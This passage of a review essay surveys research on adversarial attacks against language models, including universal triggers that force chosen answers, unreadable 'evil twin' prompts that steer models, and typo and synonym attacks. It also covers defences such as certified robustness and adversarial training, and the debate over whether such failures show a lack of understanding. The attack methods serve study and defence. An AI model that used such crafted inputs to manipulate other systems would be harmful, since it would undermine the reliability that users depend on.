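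Each trigger for question answering contained the answer it was meant to produce. One built around "new york" made BiDAF, an older reading system, give that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. The trigger for "why" questions succeeded 31.6% of the time. (The 72% in the paper's abstract is for a shortened trigger on a different model.) When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the triggers worked on every "who", "when" and "where" question. BiDAF apparently selected a phrase of the right type, such as a place for "where", often without using the rest of the question. Word statistics explain less here, because triggers made from high-PMI words worked little better than the target answer alone.

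### Readable prompts and their unreadable twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that could replace a readable prompt entirely. A language model gives every possible answer $a$ some probability, so each prompt produces a distribution over answers. Melamed and colleagues compared the distributions for a readable prompt $p^*$ and a candidate twin $p$ by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

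$$d_{KL}(p^* \Vert p) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(a \mid p^*) - \log P(a \mid p)\big]$$

The divergence measures how much less likely the readable prompt's answers are after the twin, averaged on a log scale. It is zero only if the two prompts produce the same distribution of answers. Suppose the readable prompt gives "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the twin gives each answer 50% of the time. The divergence is then 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

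Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each readable prompt and searched for the string that made those answers most likely. For comparison, they had GPT-4 guess the prompt from the answers. The table gives two of their examples, with the divergence from the original prompt in brackets.

| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Twin found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? (16.3) | Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect (4.4) |
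| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? (19.4) | Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno (3.7) |

The scores don't show that the model understands gibberish better than English. KL divergence also depends on the wording and length of answers, so two prompts for the same facts can score far apart. The search also had direct access to the model's probabilities, while GPT-4 was given only the answers. Across 100 prompts, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when the search started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

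The twins also have more meaning than they appear to. The second one keeps "aerate soil" and "ways", and includes "két", Hungarian for "two", a detail missing from GPT-4's guess. Another twin, for a prompt about problems that could arise from using AI, includes the Spanish "Hay" ("there are"), most of the Russian word for "which", and the Danish "vil" ("will"). A reader who knew all these languages could work out some of the meaning.

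Many twins found on Vicuna also worked on other models. When GPT-4 graded how faithful the answers were, the twins earned the top mark on 75 of 100 prompts with Google's Gemini Pro, 62 with GPT-4 itself and 36 with Claude 3 Haiku. This makes it unlikely that the effect is specific to one network.

### Which parts of the string matter

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analyzed such strings in *Evil twins are not that evil*. Each of their 208 main examples was a string of ten tokens that made Pythia-6.9B, an open model, produce a particular continuation. One string contains "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among stray symbols and ends in "they", and the model continues it with "attack the body's own tissues."

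Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the continuation. The last token was almost always essential, and it usually led naturally into the continuation, as "they" leads into "attack". To find out what the other tokens did, the researchers tried 10,000 common tokens in each position. Some of the original tokens were fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace, while others were keywords with few substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

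A few replacements changed the output in a way that made sense. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed the continuation from "making it the largest city in Arizona" to "making it the largest city in Canada". But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. In those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the continuation's new word than to its old one only 59% of the time.

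Shuffling all the tokens except the last nearly always destroyed the strings' effect, so the strings are not simply bags of keywords. Shuffling may have destroyed the effect partly by breaking up words that the tokenizer had split into pieces.

Melamed and colleagues found that replacing a token with a marker for an unknown word usually disturbed the twins more than it disturbed the readable prompts. The marker may disturb a prompt even at a position where hundreds of ordinary tokens would work, which would reconcile this result with the existence of fillers.

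### Answering questions from garbled text

A model can produce the right continuation without extracting any facts from a string. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models can extract facts from garbled text. They searched for garbled versions of short passages that two small models could turn back into the originals, then gave these versions to other models with questions in plain English. One set described invented entities, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and the other consisted of simple mathematics problems. As a baseline, they shuffled the original words and added special characters. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of five models not used in the search.

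| Passages | Original | Shuffled words | Garbled by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98 | 54 | 80 |
| Mathematics problems | 88 | 27 | 54 |

The models clearly recovered content from the garbled passages. Shuffled words alone were enough to answer about half of the factual questions, but the search added 26 or 27 points on both sets. Scores fell more on the mathematics problems, perhaps because solving a problem depends on knowing how its parts are related. "Twice" and "86" are of little use if the model can't tell which quantity is twice the other.

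Duan and colleagues also found that deleting a word that came from the original passage usually changed the model's final vector more than deleting the noise around it. They argue that models then recover the correct order of these keywords, because the internal vectors for the garbled and original passages become more alike as the question is added. This evidence is weaker, because both inputs end with the same question, which would make their vectors more alike anyway.

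### Languages that people could not learn

In 2023, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn human languages and languages impossible for humans with equal ease. If so, a model's success with English might reflect an ability to learn any kind of pattern. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled each sentence, at random or in a fixed order for each sentence length. Others reversed all or part of the sentence, or placed a marker for the verb's number and tense four tokens or words after the verb.

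They measured learning by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 learned unaltered English best and random shuffles worst. Fixed shuffles were the next hardest, while reversed text and misplaced markers were only slightly harder than unaltered English. Kallini and colleagues attribute the pattern to information locality, the tendency of words that predict each other to stand close together. *Language Re-generation* (2026) cites later work that also identifies this as the main cause.

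Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the hardest languages were simply random or more complex. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, and no learner can predict which one a random shuffle will produce. A language with a separate word order for each sentence length is in effect many languages.

These objections are fair for the two hardest cases, but they don't apply to a version that puts every second token first, followed by the rest. That reordering follows a single, reversible rule, so a perfect predictor would score the same on it as on English. GPT-2 still did worse, which indicates a real bias toward the normal order.

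Attempts to extend the result to other languages have had mixed success. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages. For 11 of them, GPT-2 had lower perplexity on the real language than on any altered version throughout training. But Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for the model than a version of English shuffled in groups of three tokens.

*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 cases, about what chance would give. This count gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones, and some alterations were mild, such as swapping only the first and third tokens. Ziv, Lan and Chemla also used a different tokenizer and different training settings, and they acknowledge that these could have affected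 the result.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found a large gap even for reversed text. GPT-2's final loss was 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on the reversed version, but each figure comes from only one training run.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 with larger models. The table gives the percentage increase in perplexity over the matching unaltered text.

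| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| Fixed shuffle for each length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 17.0 |
| Every second token first | 30.3 | 15.0 | 10.1 |
| Part of sentence reversed | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Marker four words late | 32.9 | 13.2 | 1.2 |

The gaps for reversible rules shrink in the larger models, which seems to support Chomsky. But the larger models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they were given the altered versions, so the results show how well they adapt to a new form of English, not whether they could have learned it from scratch.

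People, too, may be more flexible than the argument assumes. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), by some of Kallini's co-authors, cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

### Indifference to meaning, or a wider code

Even if language models learned impossible languages as easily as real ones, that wouldn't show that they ignore meaning. A sentence reversed by a fixed rule still contains all the information in the original, so a model could learn to treat it as another way of writing the same thing. Jia and colleagues argue that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether this amounts to understanding.

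Another of Duan and colleagues' experiments also conflicts with the view that models handle all strings alike. They trained Llama-3-70B to follow instructions, using either readable instructions or garbled versions, with the same readable answers. It then scored 76.0% on a general benchmark with the readable instructions, 74.8% with the garbled versions, and 62.7% when random tokens replaced the instructions in training. The garbled versions must have carried information that random tokens did not. The gap was smaller for two smaller models.

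However, the code seems to consist largely of ordinary words. Performance was much worse when Duan and colleagues kept the original words out of the garbled strings. This makes a fully private language unlikely, and it fits with the fact that one of Melamed and colleagues' twins still contained "aerate soil".

Models may process ordinary English in a similar way. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that they could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in natural prompts without changing Pythia's continuation, sometimes leaving little more than a list of words. Some of the deleted words were modifiers that a person wouldn't need either. But a model that gives the same continuation without so much of a sentence's grammar may be relying mainly on keywords and short phrases, which carry some of the sentence's meaning but often not who did what to whom.

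## What goes wrong inside the model, and what repairs it

Researchers have proposed three main causes of adversarial failure. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the answer, including patterns that a small edit can break. Tokenisation can split a misspelt word into pieces that were rare in the model's training data. A small disturbance in the input can also grow as it passes through the network's layers. All three may operate at once, but they need different repairs, and the first is the most relevant to whether a model has learned what words mean.

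### Training rewards whatever predicts the answer

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers fail on altered images because they have learned "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and make no sense to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains that the features networks found in adversarial images also helped predict the labels of ordinary new images, so they are real regularities and not accidents of one training set. This would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, since both can learn the same features.

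In text, the brittle features are often easy to see, and many are single words. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are usually positive, but a competent reader knows that the word can be negated or sarcastic. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a proper test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label. If there are two labels, the texts that contain any given word should be split evenly between them.

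Real datasets don't meet this condition, because people choose and write examples unevenly. Gardner and colleagues model this as a person drawing texts from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever a negative text contains "amazing", the person throws it back with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the texts that remain, the share of those with "amazing" that are positive is

$$p(\text{positive} \mid \text{amazing}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

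If the person throws back half of the negative ones, the share is two thirds. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce this imbalance, and makes it easier to detect. In SNLI, which has three labels, an uninformative word should appear with each label a third of the time. If a word appears with one label 40% of the time, that could easily be chance after 100 occurrences (1.4 standard errors), but not after 10,000 (14 standard errors).

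Gardner and colleagues found many such words in SNLI, including "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment. They then gave a relative of BERT trained on SNLI single words instead of sentence pairs. The model gave each label a higher average probability for the 50 words most strongly associated with it than for the 50 most weakly associated. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect in real sentences may differ.

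The same account could explain some overstability. Datasets rarely contain two nearly identical texts with different labels, so a model can fit the data with a rule whose output seldom changes after a small edit. If training favours simple rules, it will tend to find one like this. BERT's trouble with sentences that differ only in who did what to whom is consistent with this explanation.

Gardner and colleagues go too far in calling every correlation between a single word and a label spurious. "Amazing" is common in favourable reviews largely because it means something favourable, and a person who saw only that word would also guess that the review was positive. By contrast, nothing in the meaning of "near" makes one sentence follow from another. The problem with "amazing" is that a model may give it the same weight even when the rest of the sentence cancels it, much as the model HotFlip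 attacked did with "terrific".

### A familiar word in unfamiliar pieces

The tokeniser of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a single token for "advanced". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, made the model read the word in two pieces. When the word was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted almost the same next tokens as for the whole word, including "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". These splits were artificial, but typos cause similar ones.

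Llama 2 normally reassembles split words in its first few layers. In each layer, a feed-forward step follows the attention step and processes each token's vector separately. To find out what each step contributes, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. They paired splits that worked with splits that failed and measured how far the copied vector moved the failed run towards the other run's word.

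In some pairs, the two words shared their last piece, as in "po" + "or", which worked, and "err" + "or", which failed. Copying the attention output of the second layer closed 53% of the gap in these pairs. In other pairs, the words shared their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Here, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention carries a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward step combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found that the two steps had the same roles in 12 models.

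Reassembly sometimes fails. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that 23% of words split into several tokens could never be decoded from the vectors of their last token.

Models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose when they fail to reassemble words from their tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) left the text of benchmark questions unchanged and altered only how it was split into tokens. When every character became a separate token, accuracy on MMLU fell by 7.3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, 24.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.1 for OLMo-2-7B. A human reader would see no difference between the two versions, so these losses come entirely from the encoding and don't by themselves show a poor grasp of English.

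A few tokens cause errors even when the spelling is correct. Developers usually train the tokeniser separately from the model and on a smaller dataset, as *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains. Its list of tokens can therefore include strings that hardly ever occur in the model's training data, which leaves their embeddings almost untrained. Researchers call these glitch tokens. When asked about "TheNitrome", OpenAI's text-davinci-003 replied that curry is a type of dish. When asked about "The Nitrome", with a space, it correctly described a game studio.

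*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that glitch tokens cluster together in embedding space, and *GlitchProber* (2024) found that they produce abnormal activity in both the attention and feed-forward steps. Adjusting activity in the middle layers repairs some glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (2026) instead splits the affected text into different tokens and leaves the model unchanged. A glitch token resembles a word a person has never learned, so a failure on one is poor evidence about words that appear millions of times in a model's training data.

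Language models seem to process ordinary typos with the same machinery as correctly spelt words. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes an experiment that switched off the neurons most involved in handling typos while models identified words. In one model, accuracy was ten points lower than when random neurons were switched off, both on clean text (87% against 97%) and on text with typos (79% against 89%).

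### How typos affect attention

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, traced the effect of typos further into the network. They changed one letter, or swapped two neighbouring ones, in 10% of the words of each question. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard typos and to 56.9% with swapped letters. When they added fillers such as "um" instead, accuracy was 84.0%.

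One explanation is that misspelled words draw attention that the model needs for other words. In one problem, typos raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the tokens from misspelled words received 67% of the attention in the layers examined. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 4 instead of 14.

But reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered scores further, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues then took 100 problems with swapped letters and restored the attention pattern from the clean question, the clean embeddings, or both. In Llama, restoring attention alone increased the loss caused by the swaps by 41%. Restoring the embeddings recovered 56% of that loss, and restoring both recovered 71%. Restoring both also recovered about half of the loss in Mistral and Gemma, but brought no clear gain in Qwen. The models apparently need to attend to the damaged pieces to work out the original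 words.

The evidence that broken tokens cause most of the loss is weaker. In a control experiment, Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.4% of GSM8K problems on clean text, 64.2% with keyboard typos and 68.2% with swapped letters. Padding the problems with ordinary words to the same number of tokens gave 66.2%, lower than with swapped letters. In the main test, the same rates of typos cut this model's accuracy to 51.8% and 42.0%, so the control experiment reproduced little of the loss it was meant to explain.

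In mathematics the cause is simpler. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the question. When a swap altered a number, the models' answers went from right to wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% otherwise. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a corrupted number is still a valid number and that nobody could recover the original from it. So some of their edits change the meaning of the question, and a careful person would give the same "wrong" answers.

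Results for Llama-3.3-70B fit this explanation. Swapping letters cut its GSM8K accuracy from 95% to 79% but did not lower its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage, where a single number seldom decides the answer. Simulated text-scanner errors broke up more tokens than swaps did, yet lowered GSM8K accuracy by only about four points.

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high effort. Averaged over four benchmarks, its accuracy on clean text was about 91% in both settings. Keyboard typos lowered accuracy by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. Swapped letters lowered accuracy by 5.0 and 8.7 points, respectively. On GSM8K, swapped letters cut accuracy from 97% to 82% without reasoning and from 96% to 73% with it.

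Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage from typos. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so the difference could be partly due to chance, and on one benchmark keyboard typos did less harm with reasoning on. The results still suggest that reasoning is a poor remedy for typos, although it greatly helped the same model handle irrelevant text.

### Flips without typos

Broken tokens can't explain every failure, because answers also change when every word remains legible. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 pairs and rewrote numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted only flips from a right answer to a wrong one.

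Han and colleagues used the "logit lens" to find where the two versions diverged. This method applies the network's final step to an earlier layer's vectors to get a provisional prediction. The table gives the average layer at which these predictions first differed. The last column gives the number of flips, out of 60, that they could undo by copying internal vectors from the original problem at the changed positions.

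| Model | Flips, names (%) | Flips, numbers (%) | First difference, flipped pairs | First difference, other pairs | Undone by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | layer 9.1 | layer 11.6 | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | layer 13.0 | layer 14.7 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | layer 17.2 | layer 19.5 | 0 |

The flip rates should be read with caution. They are shares of all pairs, and a pair counts as a flip only if the model solved the original problem, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in the number group. Zhu and colleagues measured only 39.7% accuracy on GSM8K for a later version of the model, though different prompts might explain part of the gap. Han and colleagues also leave out flips from wrong to right, so their rates don't show how far accuracy fell.

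Flipped pairs diverged earlier in all three models, but the difference was small. Given one flipped and one unflipped pair, choosing the one that diverged earlier would identify the flipped pair only 54% to 61% of the time. In Mistral, the two versions' predictions differed 1.7 times as much in flipped pairs as in other pairs at layer 4, and 9.9 times as much at the last layer. Han and colleagues describe this growth as a cascade, but some of it is inevitable because flipped pairs by definition end in different answers.

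Patching a single layer corrected most of the tested flips in Llama but almost none in Mistral and Qwen. Attempts at a lasting repair, which added an average correction to the internal vectors, did less well, fixing 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. The same outward mistake can evidently have different internal causes, so it is risky to infer a particular defect from the mistake alone.

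In their HotFlip experiments, Chan and colleagues also examined the inside of GPT-2 and found that different measures of damage gave different results. Replacing 30% of the text with random tokens changed GPT-2's continuation about as much as replacing it with random words, but prediction error rose from 3.92 on clean text to 8.57 with random tokens and 7.38 with random words. Shuffling nearby tokens left the internal vectors fairly similar to the originals, while typos changed them greatly. The typo result is partly an artefact, because a typo adds tokens and the later ones no longer line up with those in the clean text.

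Chan and colleagues also restored the clean output of one attention head (a unit within the attention step) at a time. Restoring heads that tend to copy tokens into the output helped most. After random token changes, a head's copying score had a correlation of 0.74 with how much of the error was undone by restoring it. They caution that this doesn't prove copying itself was responsible.

### Correcting the text

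The most direct repair is to correct the text before the model reads it. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B had lost to keyboard typos on yes-or-no questions. On GSM8K with swapped letters, the spell-checker increased the loss by 29% because it replaced some misspelt words with the wrong word. Asking the model to correct the text itself cut accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

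Restoring the exact original tokens brought accuracy back completely. Zhu and colleagues infer that the models' reasoning was intact and only the input was damaged. But the restored input was identical to the clean one, so accuracy had to return to its original level.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the text. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

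$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of permitted versions of the text $x$, such as all those made by replacing words with listed synonyms, and $y$ is the correct label. Training alternates between the inner step, which attacks the model, and the outer step, which adjusts the model to withstand the attack.

In practice, the inner maximum can't be computed exactly because a text has too many possible versions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues allowed each word up to eight substitutes, which gave a typical IMDB review about $10^{31}$ versions. Adversarial training therefore relies on the bad cases a quick search finds, and a more thorough search may later find others. A method that needs less computation adds randomly altered copies to the training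 data, but these seldom include the worst combinations of substitutes.

A model can also learn from training data when its answer should change. Gardner and colleagues propose editing existing examples and relabelling them, so that about half the edits change the label. If the edits are also independent of the words they affect, single words stop predicting the label. They checked two sets of edited examples. For a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the detectable correlations between single words and labels disappeared. For IMDB reviews, every edit changed the label, and the correlations remained about as common as before.

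### Guarantees for every choice of synonyms

Jia and colleagues avoided the search by calculating a limit on how bad any combination of substitutes could be. Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range.

Suppose a review contains "good", which may be replaced by "fine" or "decent", and each word's embedding has only two numbers. In this example, with invented values, "good" is (0.8, 0.2), "fine" is (0.5, 0.1) and "decent" is (0.7, 0.4). Whichever word is used, the first number is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the second is between 0.1 and 0.4. If the classifier doubles the first number and subtracts the second, the result is at least 2(0.5) − 0.4 = 0.6. If the rest of the review contributes −0.3, the total is at least 0.3. A positive total means a favourable review, so no permitted substitution can change the answer.

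The limit is below the true minimum, which is 0.9 for "fine", because no word combines the lowest first number with the highest second one. If the rest of the review contributed −0.8, the answer would still be safe, but the calculation couldn't prove it. This gap grows from layer to layer. Jia and colleagues kept it small by training the network on a weighted sum of its ordinary loss and the calculated upper limit on its loss. The table gives their results for a convolutional network on IMDB reviews, with all figures in per cent.

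| Training | Accuracy on clean text | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Random altered copies added | – | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Interval bounds | 81 | 75.0 | 74.2 |

For 74.2% of reviews, the network provably gives the right answer whichever permitted substitutes an attacker chooses. The method lowered accuracy on clean text by eight points. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same idea to single-character changes as well as synonyms. But neither method suits large transformers. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges become too wide to be useful in BERT.

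Random smoothing gives a guarantee without looking inside the network. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace words in the input with random synonyms many times over and let the classifier's answers vote. In the notation of *CluCERT* (2025), which applies the idea to large language models, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(w) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big[f(T(w)) = c\big]$$

where $T(w)$ is a random variation of the text $w$ and $c$ is a label. The guarantee comes from the overlap between variations. Suppose an attacker replaces a word, and 90% of the random variations are shared between the old text and the new one. The vote for any label can then change by at most ten percentage points, so a label that was winning by 75% to 25% must still win.

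Ye and colleagues' method works on BERT because it needs only the classifier's answers. It runs the classifier many times for each text, and it can reduce accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that accuracy on clean text fell from 96% to 82%, and attributes the drop to chains of supposed synonyms that link unrelated words. The paper's own method provided guarantees for 76.5% of IMDB reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews.

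### Subtracting the average shift

Most users who misspell a word aren't trying to fool the model, so a worst-case guarantee may be more than they need. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, address random changes instead. They observe that such changes don't just scatter a model's scores around their original values. They also tend to push the scores in a consistent direction. If $M(x)$ is a score and $\delta$ is a random change to the input, the average shift is

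$$b(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[M(x + \delta) - M(x)\big]$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero. A clean question scores +1.0, but reformatted versions of it average −0.4. The shift is −1.4, and subtracting it brings the average back to +1.0. Zhou and colleagues estimate the shift for each input with a linear formula fitted to pairs of clean and altered prompts. They don't need the correct answers to do this, and the model still runs only once per prompt.

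They tested the correction on classification tasks in which altered prompts had lowered accuracy. Format edits changed the prompt's layout, and text edits included typos and invisible characters. The table gives the average share of the lost accuracy that the correction recovered and the percentage change in accuracy on clean prompts.

| Model | Format: loss recovered (%) | Format: change on clean prompts (%) | Text: loss recovered (%) | Text: change on clean prompts (%) |
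|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 | −4.9 | 66.4 | −16.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 67.8 | −3.7 | 51.1 | −12.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 93.4 | −2.9 | 55.2 | −1.1 |

Results varied greatly between tasks, and some of the drawbacks are large for a user who rarely makes mistakes. The correction also allowed probabilistic guarantees for more prompts. For edits to format, the share of prompts on which Qwen-3-8B was guaranteed to answer at least 90% of random variations correctly rose from 9.4% to 55.7%. An attacker who searches for bad variations could still find the ones the model gets wrong.

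In a preliminary test on GSM8K, edits to the text lowered Qwen-3-8B's score by 34.3 points. Correcting the vectors in the first layer recovered 63% of that drop, but correcting them in a late layer made the drop considerably worse. The correction is trained only to reproduce what the model does with clean prompts, so it can't add knowledge that the model lacks. Where it works, the altered prompt must still have contained most of the information needed for the right answer.

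### Robust to synonyms, blind to antonyms

A model can gain stability by becoming less sensitive to differences between words, including differences that matter. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this by attacking BERT in two ways on MultiNLI. One was an ordinary synonym attack. The other replaced one word with an antonym and succeeded if BERT's answer stayed the same when it should have changed. The table shows the effects of different kinds of training, in per cent.

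| Training | Accuracy on clean text | Success of synonym attack | Success of antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial (A2T) | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| Balanced | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |

Training with random synonyms gave the best protection against synonym attacks but made BERT miss more antonyms. The effect was larger in RoBERTa, where the antonym attack's success rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. Swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the right answer, so the success rates are probably too high, but that doesn't explain the increase.

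As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose balanced training, which moves the model's internal vector for a text closer to the vector for its synonym version and further from the vector for its antonym version. This reduced both kinds of error without lowering accuracy on clean text. However, it protected less against synonyms than SAFER did, and it required lists of both synonyms and antonyms.

A classifier can be made stable against synonyms without training. If a program replaces "film", "movie" and "picture" with a single code before the classifier reads them, the classifier must give the same answer whichever word the writer used. This proves stability for those three words, even if the classifier's label for each code was chosen at random. The synonym table records that the words are interchangeable, but not what a film is or how "not" affects the rest of a sentence.

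Jia and colleagues considered such a table built from their lists of neighbouring words. Because each word's neighbours have neighbours too, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They used interval bounds instead, and describe the resulting robustness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding language. One classifier they trained this way averages the vectors of all the words in a review, so it ignores word order. It was guaranteed to be right on 68.9% of IMDB reviews, compared with 63.0% for an LSTM, which reads the words in sequence.

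## The arguments from failure to absence of meaning

A classifier can treat "film" and "movie" alike without any grasp of what a film is, so passing a robustness test doesn't establish understanding. Critics of language models instead infer a lack of understanding from failed tests. Some rely on the failures alone. David Lobina argues from the fact that gibberish can steer a model much as sentences do, and others argue that word statistics already explain everything a model does.

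### The robustness argument

Suppose a student does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on tests that other teachers set. The tutor will start to wonder whether the student memorised the answers. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use this example to introduce an argument they call the robustness strategy. Applied to language, it runs:

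1. If a model understands the words in a question, it should do well on every kind of task for which that understanding is enough.
2. The model fails some task of that kind.
3. So we should be less confident that it understands the words, because understanding is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Critics often draw a stronger conclusion. James Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites a study in which ChatGPT's answers changed 20% to 40% of the time when researchers reworded a question slightly. In another study, GPT-4's accuracy on a logic problem fell from over 95% to about 40% when researchers added irrelevant rules and reordered the premises. Fodor infers from results like the first that language models "do not truly understand the meaning of the language they process" in the way a person would.

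Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Fodor also reports that ChatGPT changes its answer to the same question much more often than people do, so rewording probably doesn't account for all of the 20% to 40%. In another of Fodor's examples, models trained on neuroscience articles with the characters reversed predicted the results of experiments slightly better than models trained on normal text. Fodor infers that such models don't rely on the features of an article that people use. That may be true, but reversing the characters removes no information, and a method unlike ours can still be a good one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call the assumption that it can't be "mechanistic chauvinism". In their example, a model that adds numbers by an unusual but general algorithm is competent at addition, whereas one that looks up memorised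 sums is not.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) has a cleaner case. (The Fodor in the title is the philosopher Jerry Fodor, not James.) It tests a transformer that Lake and Baroni had trained to learn small artificial languages from a few examples. Within the same language, the model could succeed on the pattern "x surround y after z thrice" with some words and fail with others. Of 100 random strings in one language, it handled 51 perfectly and 24 imperfectly, and got 25 wrong every time. The paper compares this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". Typos and odd formatting can't explain these errors, but a small model built for one kind of task is a poor guide to general chat models.

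### How much a failure should lower our confidence

The robustness argument is an argument about probabilities, so its strength depends on how likely the failure would be if the model did understand. Let $U$ be the hypothesis that the model understands and $F$ the failure. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(U \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(F \mid U)\,P(U) + P(F \mid \neg U)\,P(\neg U)}$$

In an example with invented numbers, we consider it equally likely before the test that the model understands and that it doesn't, so $P(U)$ is 0.5. A model that understands would fail the test 30% of the time, and one that doesn't would fail 90% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the model understands falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.45), or 0.25.

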